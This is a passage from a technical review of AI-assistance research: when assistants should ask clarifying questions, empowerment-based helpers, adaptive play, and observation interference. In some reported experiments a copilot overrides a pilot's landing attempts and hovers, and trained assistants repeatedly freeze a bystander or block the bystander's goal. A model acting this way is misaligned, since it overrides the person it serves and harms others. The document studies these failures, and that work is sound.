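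2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against every interpretation. The weighted average is the value of giving that answer now.
3. If the user can make corrections, the model imagines what a user with each interpretation would write, updates its probabilities and scores a new answer.
4. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it imagines the reply under every interpretation, updates its probabilities and works out the value of acting afterwards.
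5. REVOIR asks the best question only if asking is worth more than answering now.

Let $b$ be the current belief, $b'$ the belief after the user's next message, and $R(b)$ the value of acting once. Then

$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + E[R(b') - C_{\text{correction}}]$$

$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = E[V_{\text{act}}(b')] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{reply}}$$

The expectation in the first line is zero if the user can't make corrections, and a user who accepts the answer adds nothing to it.

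The scores in step 1 replace a calculation with Bayes' rule. A language model could instead calculate how probable the user's exact words would be under each interpretation, but typing errors and message length often distort those probabilities.

### Two questions about a train

A person asks an assistant to book a morning train to Leeds. They are visiting one of four offices there, all equally likely, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they will bring a bicycle, regardless of the office. The 8:00 train arrives in time for every office but doesn't carry bicycles, so it is worth 10 to a person without a bicycle and 0 to a person with one. The 8:30 carries bicycles but arrives a little late, so it is worth 7 either way. Each question the assistant asks subtracts 0.3 from this value.

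If the assistant doesn't ask a question, it should book the 8:00, which is worth 9 on average. It could ask which office the person is visiting or whether they are bringing a bicycle.

One way to compare the questions is by *information gain*, the expected fall in entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$. The other is by value of information, which is how much the answer improves the decision on average:

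$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a E[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a E[U(a)]$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer and $U(a)$ is the value of action $a$.

| Question | Information gain | Average value after the answer | Value of information | Less the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which office? | 2.00 bits | 9.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Bringing a bicycle? | 0.47 bits | 9.7 | 0.7 | +0.4 |

The first question removes more than four times as much uncertainty, but the assistant would book the 8:00 whatever the answer. The answer to the second is probably "no", which would change nothing, but one time in ten asking it prevents the person from being stuck on the platform with a bicycle.

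Information gain is a special case of REVOIR's calculation. If the assistant's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true intent, the value of a question equals its information gain.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a simpler version of the rule, without corrections, on guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping. This version did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It accounts for the stakes, which a rule such as "ask until 90 per cent sure" does not. In these tests, a right diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a right guess about an animal.

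A missing fact can lower the best possible outcome and still not be worth asking about, because it doesn't change the best plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which the assistant's records are incomplete and a solver works out which missing facts would change the best plan. In one task, a sweet maker's records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. The maltose price is also outdated, and correcting it does change the blend.

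An answer is useful only if the assistant then acts on it well. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10, and each plan a language model drafts has a 70 per cent chance of being within 0.5 of the best possible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a bound that, in this case, allows a single draft to fall short of the best plan by up to 3.35 on average, far more than the 0.7 that asking the bicycle question can gain. If the assistant picks the best of five independent drafts, the bound drops to about 0.52.

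### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Suppose the assistant can book the 8:00, show the person the booking and change it if they object. If having to correct the booking subtracts $k$ from its value, acting first is worth $9 + 0.1(7-k)$, or $9.7 - 0.1k$. Asking first is worth $9.7 - 0.3 = 9.4$. The assistant should therefore book without asking whenever $k$ is less than 3. This threshold is ten times the 0.3 subtracted for asking, because everyone has to answer the question but only one person in ten has to make a correction.

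If changing the ticket is easy and $k$ is 1, acting first is worth 9.6. If the railway charges a large fee and $k$ is 5, acting first is worth 9.2 and the assistant should ask. The value of acting first also depends on whether the person notices the mistake. If the change is easy but the person notices only half the mistakes, acting first is worth 9.3, so asking is again better.

People's corrections can also be vague. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the client in 79 planning sessions. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact the assistant needed. A language model playing the client left out the fact only 7 per cent of the time. If a bare "no" leads to several more wrong guesses, correcting the assistant could easily take so much effort that asking first would have been better. An assistant trained with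 simulated users who readily supply the missing fact is likely to underestimate that effort.

### Testing REVOIR on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. A language model played a user who had a particular meaning in mind, and the same model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. REVOIR's cost function gave each message a word budget, with no penalty within the budget and a penalty that rose to 1 at twice the budget. The penalty covers reading and typing but not interruption, so a short question carries no penalty even at a moment when LookOut would have stayed silent.

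The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. REVOIR and the version that maximises information gain had the same middle-sized budget.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions, if the user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
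| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.45 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Ask until confident | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 6.9 | 0.52 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.57 |

When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked half as many questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell from 4.4 to 3.5. The total fell at every budget except the smallest, where it rose slightly. None of the other methods adapted this way.

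REVOIR's advantage here is mostly that it takes less effort from the user. When the user could correct answers, three methods scored 0.57, and REVOIR needed the fewest messages from the user. Accuracy had little room to improve, since the same model scored only 0.62 when it was given the correct answer and only had to reword it. With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, REVOIR answered more accurately than ordinary reasoning. The information-gain and confidence methods came close to REVOIR's accuracy when answers were final, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

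When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from five versions, an option the game hadn't allowed for. With some reasoning effort, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, because the judge didn't penalise extra length. Listing several answers is often a good way to avoid asking for clarification about a film, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to book one train.

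### Cooking breakfast for a stranger

The second test, ADAPT, is a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant has to make something like an omelette for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking. These are the results, using Llama-3.1-70B, for people the assistant had no information about:

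| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 29% | 0 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 37% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 56% | 2.0 |
| Assistant told the preferences | 66% | 0 |

When the examples included the person's own profile, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a fine-tuned model that had trained on the same people. The 56 per cent it satisfied without that profile better indicates how it would perform for someone new. In both cases, it asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model.

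Much of this gain came from how REVOIR represented its belief, because even a correct formula for the value of a question helps little if the assistant has a poor list of possible answers. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each possible preference. Another version used the same rule for asking but kept six guesses at the person's whole set of preferences. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent, no better than ordinary reasoning.

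Asking two questions led to better results than asking 22. *Always ask* had far more information but apparently used it less well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly found that, in software tasks, extra questions often stopped helping or made results worse, partly because they filled the model's input with irrelevant details. Its model trained to ask questions matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

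REVOIR may also have stopped asking questions too soon. Questions carried almost no penalty in this test, and an assistant that knew the preferences did ten points better. One possible reason is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss facts that matter only in combination. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a transport planner doesn't know that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. Learning this limit alone leaves the best plan unchanged, but once the planner knows the day's other facts, not knowing the limit can make the plan about 14 per cent worse. A one-step calculation gives a question about the limit no value at the start, so the assistant might end the conversation before the question becomes useful.

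All the users in both tests were language models. As a partial check, nine people read logged conversations from the first test and judged whether the last answer was satisfactory. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They were also more lenient, accepting 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies like "just go with your best guess". But nobody has yet tested it on people who want something themselves and are affected by the result.

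### Thinking longer and asking less

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask questions. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models followed a similar trend. The researchers think the models spent the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether they had understood the question.

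This doesn't happen in every setting. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested agents on long web searches and found that raising the effort of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high increased the share of ambiguities it recognised from 37 to 47 per cent. That test rewarded agents for spotting ambiguity, and even at high effort the model missed more than half of it.

Current models are also poor at choosing what to ask. For many of the facts that change the best plan, Tang and colleagues added a "twin" that sounds just as important but makes no difference. For example, one vehicle's early return time changes the routes and another's doesn't. Before submitting a plan, three of the four models they tested learned 39 to 52 per cent of the useful facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. The fourth hardly asked anything. On the largest tasks, the models no longer favoured useful facts,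 although GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task. In 58 per cent of tasks, even that model, the best of the four, produced a first plan that couldn't be carried out. When the models had all the facts from the start, most of their plans worked, so their main difficulty was finding out what they needed to know.

### Revising the list of goals

REVOIR's five interpretations are guesses, which it can replace as the conversation goes on. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) build this kind of change into the game in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their *open-universe assistance game* replaces the single fixed θ with a changing set of goals, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. For example, someone may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12 and then add that it must contain no dairy.

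Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals, remove those that no longer fit and rank the rest. An earlier version, in Ma's master's thesis, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), followed Bayes' rule more closely. In that version, the model plays a person who wants cocoa, then one who wants noodles, and calculates how likely each would be to say "I'd like something sweet". The list of goals also includes an "unspecified goal", for which the model plays a person with no stated aim. If somebody says "I'd like something refreshing", the person with no stated aim is more likely to say this than either of the others, so the assistant proposes new goals.

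This is a direct attempt to fix the coffee machine's failure to account for its owner's diet. If the machine's list had included an unspecified goal, it could at least have detected that something was missing.

Noticing that a goal is missing from the list is easier than finding it. In the 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues tested their ranking method, which compares goals two at a time, on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the true goal was on the list, the method picked it every time, while asking a model for the most likely goal or for a set of probabilities worked 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When a model had to write the list itself, the ranking method was right 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the other methods they tried. In longer simulated tasks (shopping, housework and programming), at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, but it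 used somewhat more computing. Language models simulated the users and scored most of the results.

### How well a model knows that it is unsure

All these methods rely on a language model to estimate how likely each goal is. If those estimates are wrong, the calculated value of every question is wrong too. In the train example, asking about the bicycle is worthwhile when its probability is above about 4 per cent. An assistant that wrongly estimated 2 per cent would book the 8:00 without asking, even if it calculated the value of the question correctly from that estimate.

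In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured this kind of self-knowledge with a puzzle. A person sees a target pattern and describes its pieces one at a time, and a model has to find each piece among 24. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53 per cent of the time. The probabilities it gave to its own output implied an average confidence of 97 per cent. When the researchers separately asked it to state a probability for every piece, its average confidence in the piece it chose was 55 per cent, close to its actual accuracy.

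AUROC is a standard measure of how well a model's uncertainty distinguishes its mistakes from its successes, which being right on average doesn't show. It is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake comes with more uncertainty than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a model that was always more uncertain about its mistakes would score 1. When uncertainty was measured by the spread of their stated probabilities, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.55 and 0.66. A rule that flagged the more uncertain half of their moves would have caught 57 to 68 per cent of the mistakes, but also flagged 41 to 48 per cent of the correct moves.

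As descriptions went from over-detailed to vague, the models' stated uncertainty rose from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16, and their error rate rose from 0 to 77 per cent. Adding similar pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed the stated uncertainty, because the models tended to move their confidence onto one of the similar pieces instead of spreading it among them. In these cases, a question such as "the one with the thick spiral or the thin one?" would be easy to ask and very useful.

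The models were more likely to hold back and ask when their stated uncertainty was high, but they rarely asked. With pictures of the puzzle, the share of turns on which they asked for clarification ranged from 3.5 per cent (GPT-4.1) to 16.7 per cent (GPT-5). *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found larger differences between other models. GPT-5-mini tended to ask about items it found hard, on which its accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent overall, while Qwen-7B asked less than once in a thousand turns.

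An assistant that asks whenever its confidence drops below some level will ask about vague requests but miss many requests it confidently misunderstands. Comparing the request with what is available should help, for instance by checking whether a second piece, file or contact also fits the description. REVOIR partly does this by making the model write out different interpretations before weighing them. However, its tests scored only the answers, so they don't show how accurately the model weighed the interpretations.

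Poelitz and colleagues also asked 210 people to judge recorded moves. The table shows how often the 167 who couldn't see the puzzle board would have accepted the model's choice.

| What the model's message contained | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its original words | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus a warning on moves the researchers knew were wrong | 36% | 74% |
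| The description, plus a warning when the model's stated uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |

Well-placed warnings helped a great deal, but a real assistant would have to place them without being told which of its moves are wrong. Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty discouraged people from accepting many correct moves. People accepted slightly fewer mistakes than with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants only judged recordings, and might have learned to discount bad warnings if they had kept playing. The description required no estimate of whether a move was right. It only had to state exactly which piece the model had placed, and people could then catch some of the mistakes themselves.

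## Coding assistants that help without inferring the goal

A coding assistant can write a bug-free function that isn't the one the programmer wanted. REVOIR would try to prevent this by listing what the programmer might mean and asking when the answer matters. Some researchers instead build assistants that don't infer the goal. These assistants try to increase what a person can bring about, so that the person can pursue whatever goal they have. The usual measure of this is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings.

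### Three doors in a corridor

Let $A$ be what the person does next and $S'$ the state they end up in. The empowerment of the current state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s), \qquad I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

$H$ is entropy, so $H(S' \mid s)$ is how uncertain the outcome is before the person acts, and $H(S' \mid A, s)$ is how uncertain it remains once we know what they did. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the outcome depends on the person's action. The maximum is over every way they could choose their actions.

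Suppose a person has to leave a corridor and only one door is open. They will end up in the same room whatever they do, so their empowerment is 0. If a robot opens two more doors, the person can choose among three rooms, and their empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

| Open doors | Rooms the person can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 bits |
| Three, each to a different room | 3 | 1.58 bits |
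| Three, two of them to the same room | 2 | 1 bit |
| Three, each to a room picked at random | None | 0 bits |

The robot needs to know where the doors lead, but not which room the person wants.

### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) based a method of assistance on this measure in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment). They add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to any other rewards the robot has, such as a penalty for collisions.

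In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach. Across 100 trials, Du and colleagues compared an assistant that used empowerment with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
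| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Goal inference worked best with a short, correct list of possible goals. With the other lists, the assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them moved again. A better human model might have treated the waiting as a sign that the block was in the way. Empowerment avoided the problem without a better human model, but the person took nearly twice as many steps as with goal inference and the short, correct list.

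Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that shared the controls but couldn't see the landing site. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so they gave one copilot a bonus based on a rough substitute, how widely the craft's final positions varied when the program tried random controls. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent of the time with one that received no bonus. The bonus had taught the copilot to slow the craft down and keep it steady. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot's attempts to land and hovered, which kept every landing site within reach.

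### When more empowerment means more reward

Empowerment is useful to a person only if it helps them get what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) gave conditions under which it does in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They use *effective empowerment*, which replaces the maximum in the definition with the way the person actually behaves, and add it up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

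Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action at step $t$, $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $J$ is the reward the person earns, averaged over all the goals they might have, then

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and β is the person's reliability. The theorem has four conditions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational.
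- Every way of distributing reward over the states is equally likely, so no state is a more common goal than any other.
- The person can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The assistant looks far enough ahead, which means that $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The proof first shows that a person's actions now can't carry more information about the distant future than about their goal. By then, where the person started no longer matters, so their actions now are linked to where they end up only through their goal. The proof then shows that if the person's actions reveal a lot about the goal, they must be gaining reward by choosing well, because a Boltzmann-rational person acts differently under different goals only if some actions are worth more to them than others.

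The reward runs from 0 to 1. For a person with β = 2, raising effective empowerment from 0.1 to 0.2 nats raises the guaranteed reward from 0.43 to 0.61. The guaranteed reward is a minimum, so the actual reward could fall while the minimum rises. The minimum also applies to the average reward across goals, so it guarantees little to a person with one particular goal.

The condition on goals is the hardest to accept, because people want some things far more often than others. Myers and colleagues say other distributions of goals would require a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. To apply that correction, the assistant would need to know which goals are common, which is part of the information the method was meant to do without.

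The algorithm trains one network to predict future states from the person's latest action and another to predict them without it. The difference between the predictions measures how much the action affected those states, and the assistant receives it as a reward. In tests with simulated people in three kitchens from the cooking game *Overcooked*, teams with this assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for teams whose assistant acted at random. An assistant that inferred the reward did no better than the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so it was a weak baseline.

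### Stopping at a real choice

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to write the code anyone would have written next and to stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

The training data consists of finished programs. For each one, the method does the following:

1. It cuts the program at a random point and treats everything before the cut as what the programmer has typed.
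2. A language model that hasn't seen the task calculates how likely each next piece of the real program was, given the text so far.
3. The method multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest stretch whose product stays above a threshold.
4. It trains the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop.

Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in". The figures below are illustrative.

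| Next piece of the program | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| range( | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| n | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ): | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| First word inside the loop | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to finish the line and leave the body of the loop to the programmer. The training signal comes from finished programs, so nobody has to rate the assistant's suggestions.

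The link with empowerment is an inequality. If $\ell$ is the next piece of text and $\ell^+$ the later text, then

$$I(\ell;\ell^+ \mid \text{text so far}) \le H(\ell \mid \text{text so far})$$

If a piece of code is easy to predict, the right-hand side is small, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program. The assistant might as well type it and bring the programmer sooner to a point where their choice matters.

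However, the inequality holds in only one direction. A variable's name can be hard to predict even when the choice doesn't matter, and the assistant may still stop there. The method also ignores the stakes, applying the same threshold to a comment as to a command that deletes a database. An assistant using the off-switch calculation would ask for approval much sooner for the command than for the comment.

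Empower also relies on some guessing. It predicts what programmers usually write, so someone who wants something unusual will get the usual completion. But it doesn't commit to a guess when several continuations are plausible. Puig and colleagues' household helper similarly fetched plates that would be needed at either table, although it kept a list of goals.

### Simulated programmers and 18 real ones

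Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, simulated the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code of its own. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

| Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
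| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The alternatives included the same models without training, with or without a limit on length, and models trained to write a fixed number of words or word fragments. With Llama, the simulated programmer accepted 65 per cent of suggestions from the untrained, length-limited model and 67 per cent of Empower's, but solved far fewer problems with the untrained model. Short suggestions are easy to accept, but they are less useful if they end in the wrong place.

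When a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, acted as the programmer, Empower still came first with all three assistant models, though its lead with Qwen3-8B was only 21.8 to 19.8 per cent, within the margin of error. The comparison also doesn't include a programmer working alone, so it ranks the assistants without showing how much any of them helped.

In the human study, 18 people worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it unaided and then up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The baseline assistant was an untrained Llama model that could write at most 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time.

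| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant, as were the differences in acceptance and deletion. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so people would probably have deleted fewer characters from each one anyway. People also accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, roughly 17 per person compared with 21. They seem to have liked that the assistant interrupted less and that its suggestions were right somewhat more often. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether it helped people finish sooner.

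After a pilot, the researchers also lowered the threshold in this study from about 0.8 to 1/16, which would let the assistant continue into the loop in the example above. Real programmers apparently wanted it to do more than the obvious parts.

### Options nobody wants

An assistant that ignores the goal can also ignore good evidence about it. Suppose the person in the corridor wants the kitchen 90 per cent of the time, and the study and the bathroom 5 per cent of the time each. The robot has time to open only two doors. If the room the person wants is closed, they pick one of the open doors at random.

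| Doors the robot opens | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Chance that the room they want is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and study | 1 bit | 0.38 bits | 95% |
| Study and bathroom | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10% |

The two plans score equally on the original measure. Leaving the kitchen shut scores higher on effective empowerment, because someone who nearly always goes to the kitchen is hardly making a choice. The 2024 theorem doesn't apply, since the goals aren't equally likely. An assistant that simply counted how often the person went to the kitchen would correctly open the kitchen door.

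Many worthwhile goals close off other options. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new child has fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) make a different criticism in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Empowerment counts what a person could do with perfect skill, so a door with a keypad adds an option even if the person can't remember the code. They propose going through all the goals a person might have and estimating how likely this person, with their actual habits and limits, would be to achieve each one. If $C_g$ is that probability, reduced for delay, the person's power is

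$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{2}$$

Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours options that people can rely on. This measure solves the problem of the forgotten code but not that of the kitchen, since it still counts every goal equally. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately, because they doubt that a machine can identify people's real goals and want to find out whether an assistant can be both safe and useful without trying to. Their paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

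Du and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. In their grid, an assistant that had wrongly put a block on the goal could have rescued the person by switching to empowerment. It seems sensible to infer the goal when the evidence is good and widen the person's options when it isn't, but someone would still have to decide when to switch.

### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a coding assistant that suggests a change to shared infrastructure, which suits its user but breaks other developers' work. The assistant doesn't serve those developers at all, so this differs from the case where users with conflicting goals teach the same machine.

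Yang and colleagues built small grids, 5 squares by 5, containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The bystander's loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead and added up over the episode. If $D_B$ is positive, the bystander's actions have less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

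They generated 400 layouts and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | User's empowerment | User's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
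| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't move them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment version had less reason to freeze anyone, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Its lower rate may therefore be due more to that simplification than to any general advantage of empowerment.

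They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the trained assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense $\eta$ more times than the random one does, each time reducing the bystander's total by at least $\delta$. If everything else the assistant does adds back at most $\varepsilon$ to that total, the bystander loses whenever $\eta\delta > \varepsilon$. The argument is mostly arithmetic, but it makes clear that the assistant has to take opportunities for harm often, not just have them. How often it takes them depends on its objective.

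The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these figures hard to interpret. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant did not move the box because the user didn't need that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident. The measure counts this difference as a loss, although an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as stuck.

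One possible remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a further test, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

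A plain sum also doesn't depend on how power is distributed. Two people with 2 bits each have the same total as one with 4 and one with none. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with the formula $-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and a larger $\xi$ gives more weight to the least powerful. With $\xi = 1$, the equal pair scores 1 and the unequal pair about −0.09. An assistant using this formula would have a strong reason to free the bystander in the corner, and less reason to give one more option to a user who already had many.

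### Reaching the best result by trial and error

A helper can also aim at exactly what the person wants without working out what that is. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) prove this for a class of repeated games in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*. The person tries to minimise some quantity, such as the effort of walking in a powered exoskeleton. The helper sees only what the person does, and never sees that quantity or estimates a formula for it.

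An earlier experiment shows how this works. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) asked people to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible by moving a mouse. The circle's size depended on the mouse position $h$ and on a number $m$ that the machine controlled:

$$c(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

The best result is $h = m = 0$, but the machine doesn't know that. Suppose it starts with $m = 0.6$.

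1. The machine holds $m$ at 0.6. The person finds that the circle is smallest at $h = 0$, and the machine records this position.
2. The machine now lets $m$ move with the mouse, so that $m = 0.6 + h$. The person finds that the circle is smallest at $h = -0.3$, which brings $m$ down to 0.3.
3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new starting point and repeats both steps.

Each round halves $m$, so after ten rounds it would be below 0.001. By tying its action to the person's, the machine lets the person steer it towards a better value. Eighty people played this version, ten from each of eight starting points, and 60 others played versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The machine's estimates approached the best values in every version, and in the simplest they closely matched the theory.

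The 2026 theorem extends this to other costs. In each round, the helper's rule confines the pair to a line (or a higher-dimensional equivalent) through their last position, and the person looks for the lowest cost along it. In a poster with the same title, Isa (2026) lists three conditions. The cost must be smooth. It must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out false bottoms, where the ground is level but a lower point exists elsewhere. And the helper's lines must be suitably aligned with the directions in which the cost falls. If $f^*$ is the lowest possible cost and $z_k$ the pair's position after $k$ rounds, then

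$$E[f(z_k) - f^*] \le \rho^k\,(f(z_0) - f^*) + \varepsilon_\infty$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In the circle game, $\rho$ is 1/4 once the person has found $h = 0$. The last term is zero for a person who responds predictably. For an erratic one, it is an error that more rounds won't remove, and it grows if the helper reacts too strongly to each move.

Adaptive play and empowerment both work without a list of goals. An empowering assistant tries to keep many outcomes within reach, whereas one using adaptive play tries to reach the outcome that is best for the person, and treats their reactions as evidence of which one that is. The adaptive-play assistant would land the spacecraft rather than hover, provided the pilot could practise enough landings.

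That need for practice limits the method's use, because the person has to feel the cost, adjust to the helper and go through many rounds while the goal stays the same. This is plausible for an exoskeleton, where every step is another trial, but not for booking a single train. The people in the experiments also had an unusually clear objective, because the researchers chose the cost and drew it on the screen. In a second test, Isa and colleagues had a helper and a learning program balance a pole on a cart together, but nobody has yet shown that the method finds what a person wants when only that person can feel the cost.

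## When the assistant controls what the person sees or wants

The people who steered the circle could see how well they were doing, and they wanted the same thing in every round. Most models of assistance assume both conditions. But an assistant that searches the web and returns a summary chooses what its user reads, and an assistant that someone talks to every day may change what that person wants.

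### A shorter list of versions

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, dropped the assumption that both players see the whole situation. In a partially observable assistance game, they still share a reward and only the person knows the goal, but each player makes their own observations of the world. After each step, the probability of what they observe is

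$$O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$$

where $s'$ is the new state. Because this depends on the assistant's action $a^A$, the assistant can change what the person sees without changing anything else. The game doesn't reduce to a POMDP as CIRL does, because the goal is no longer the only private information.

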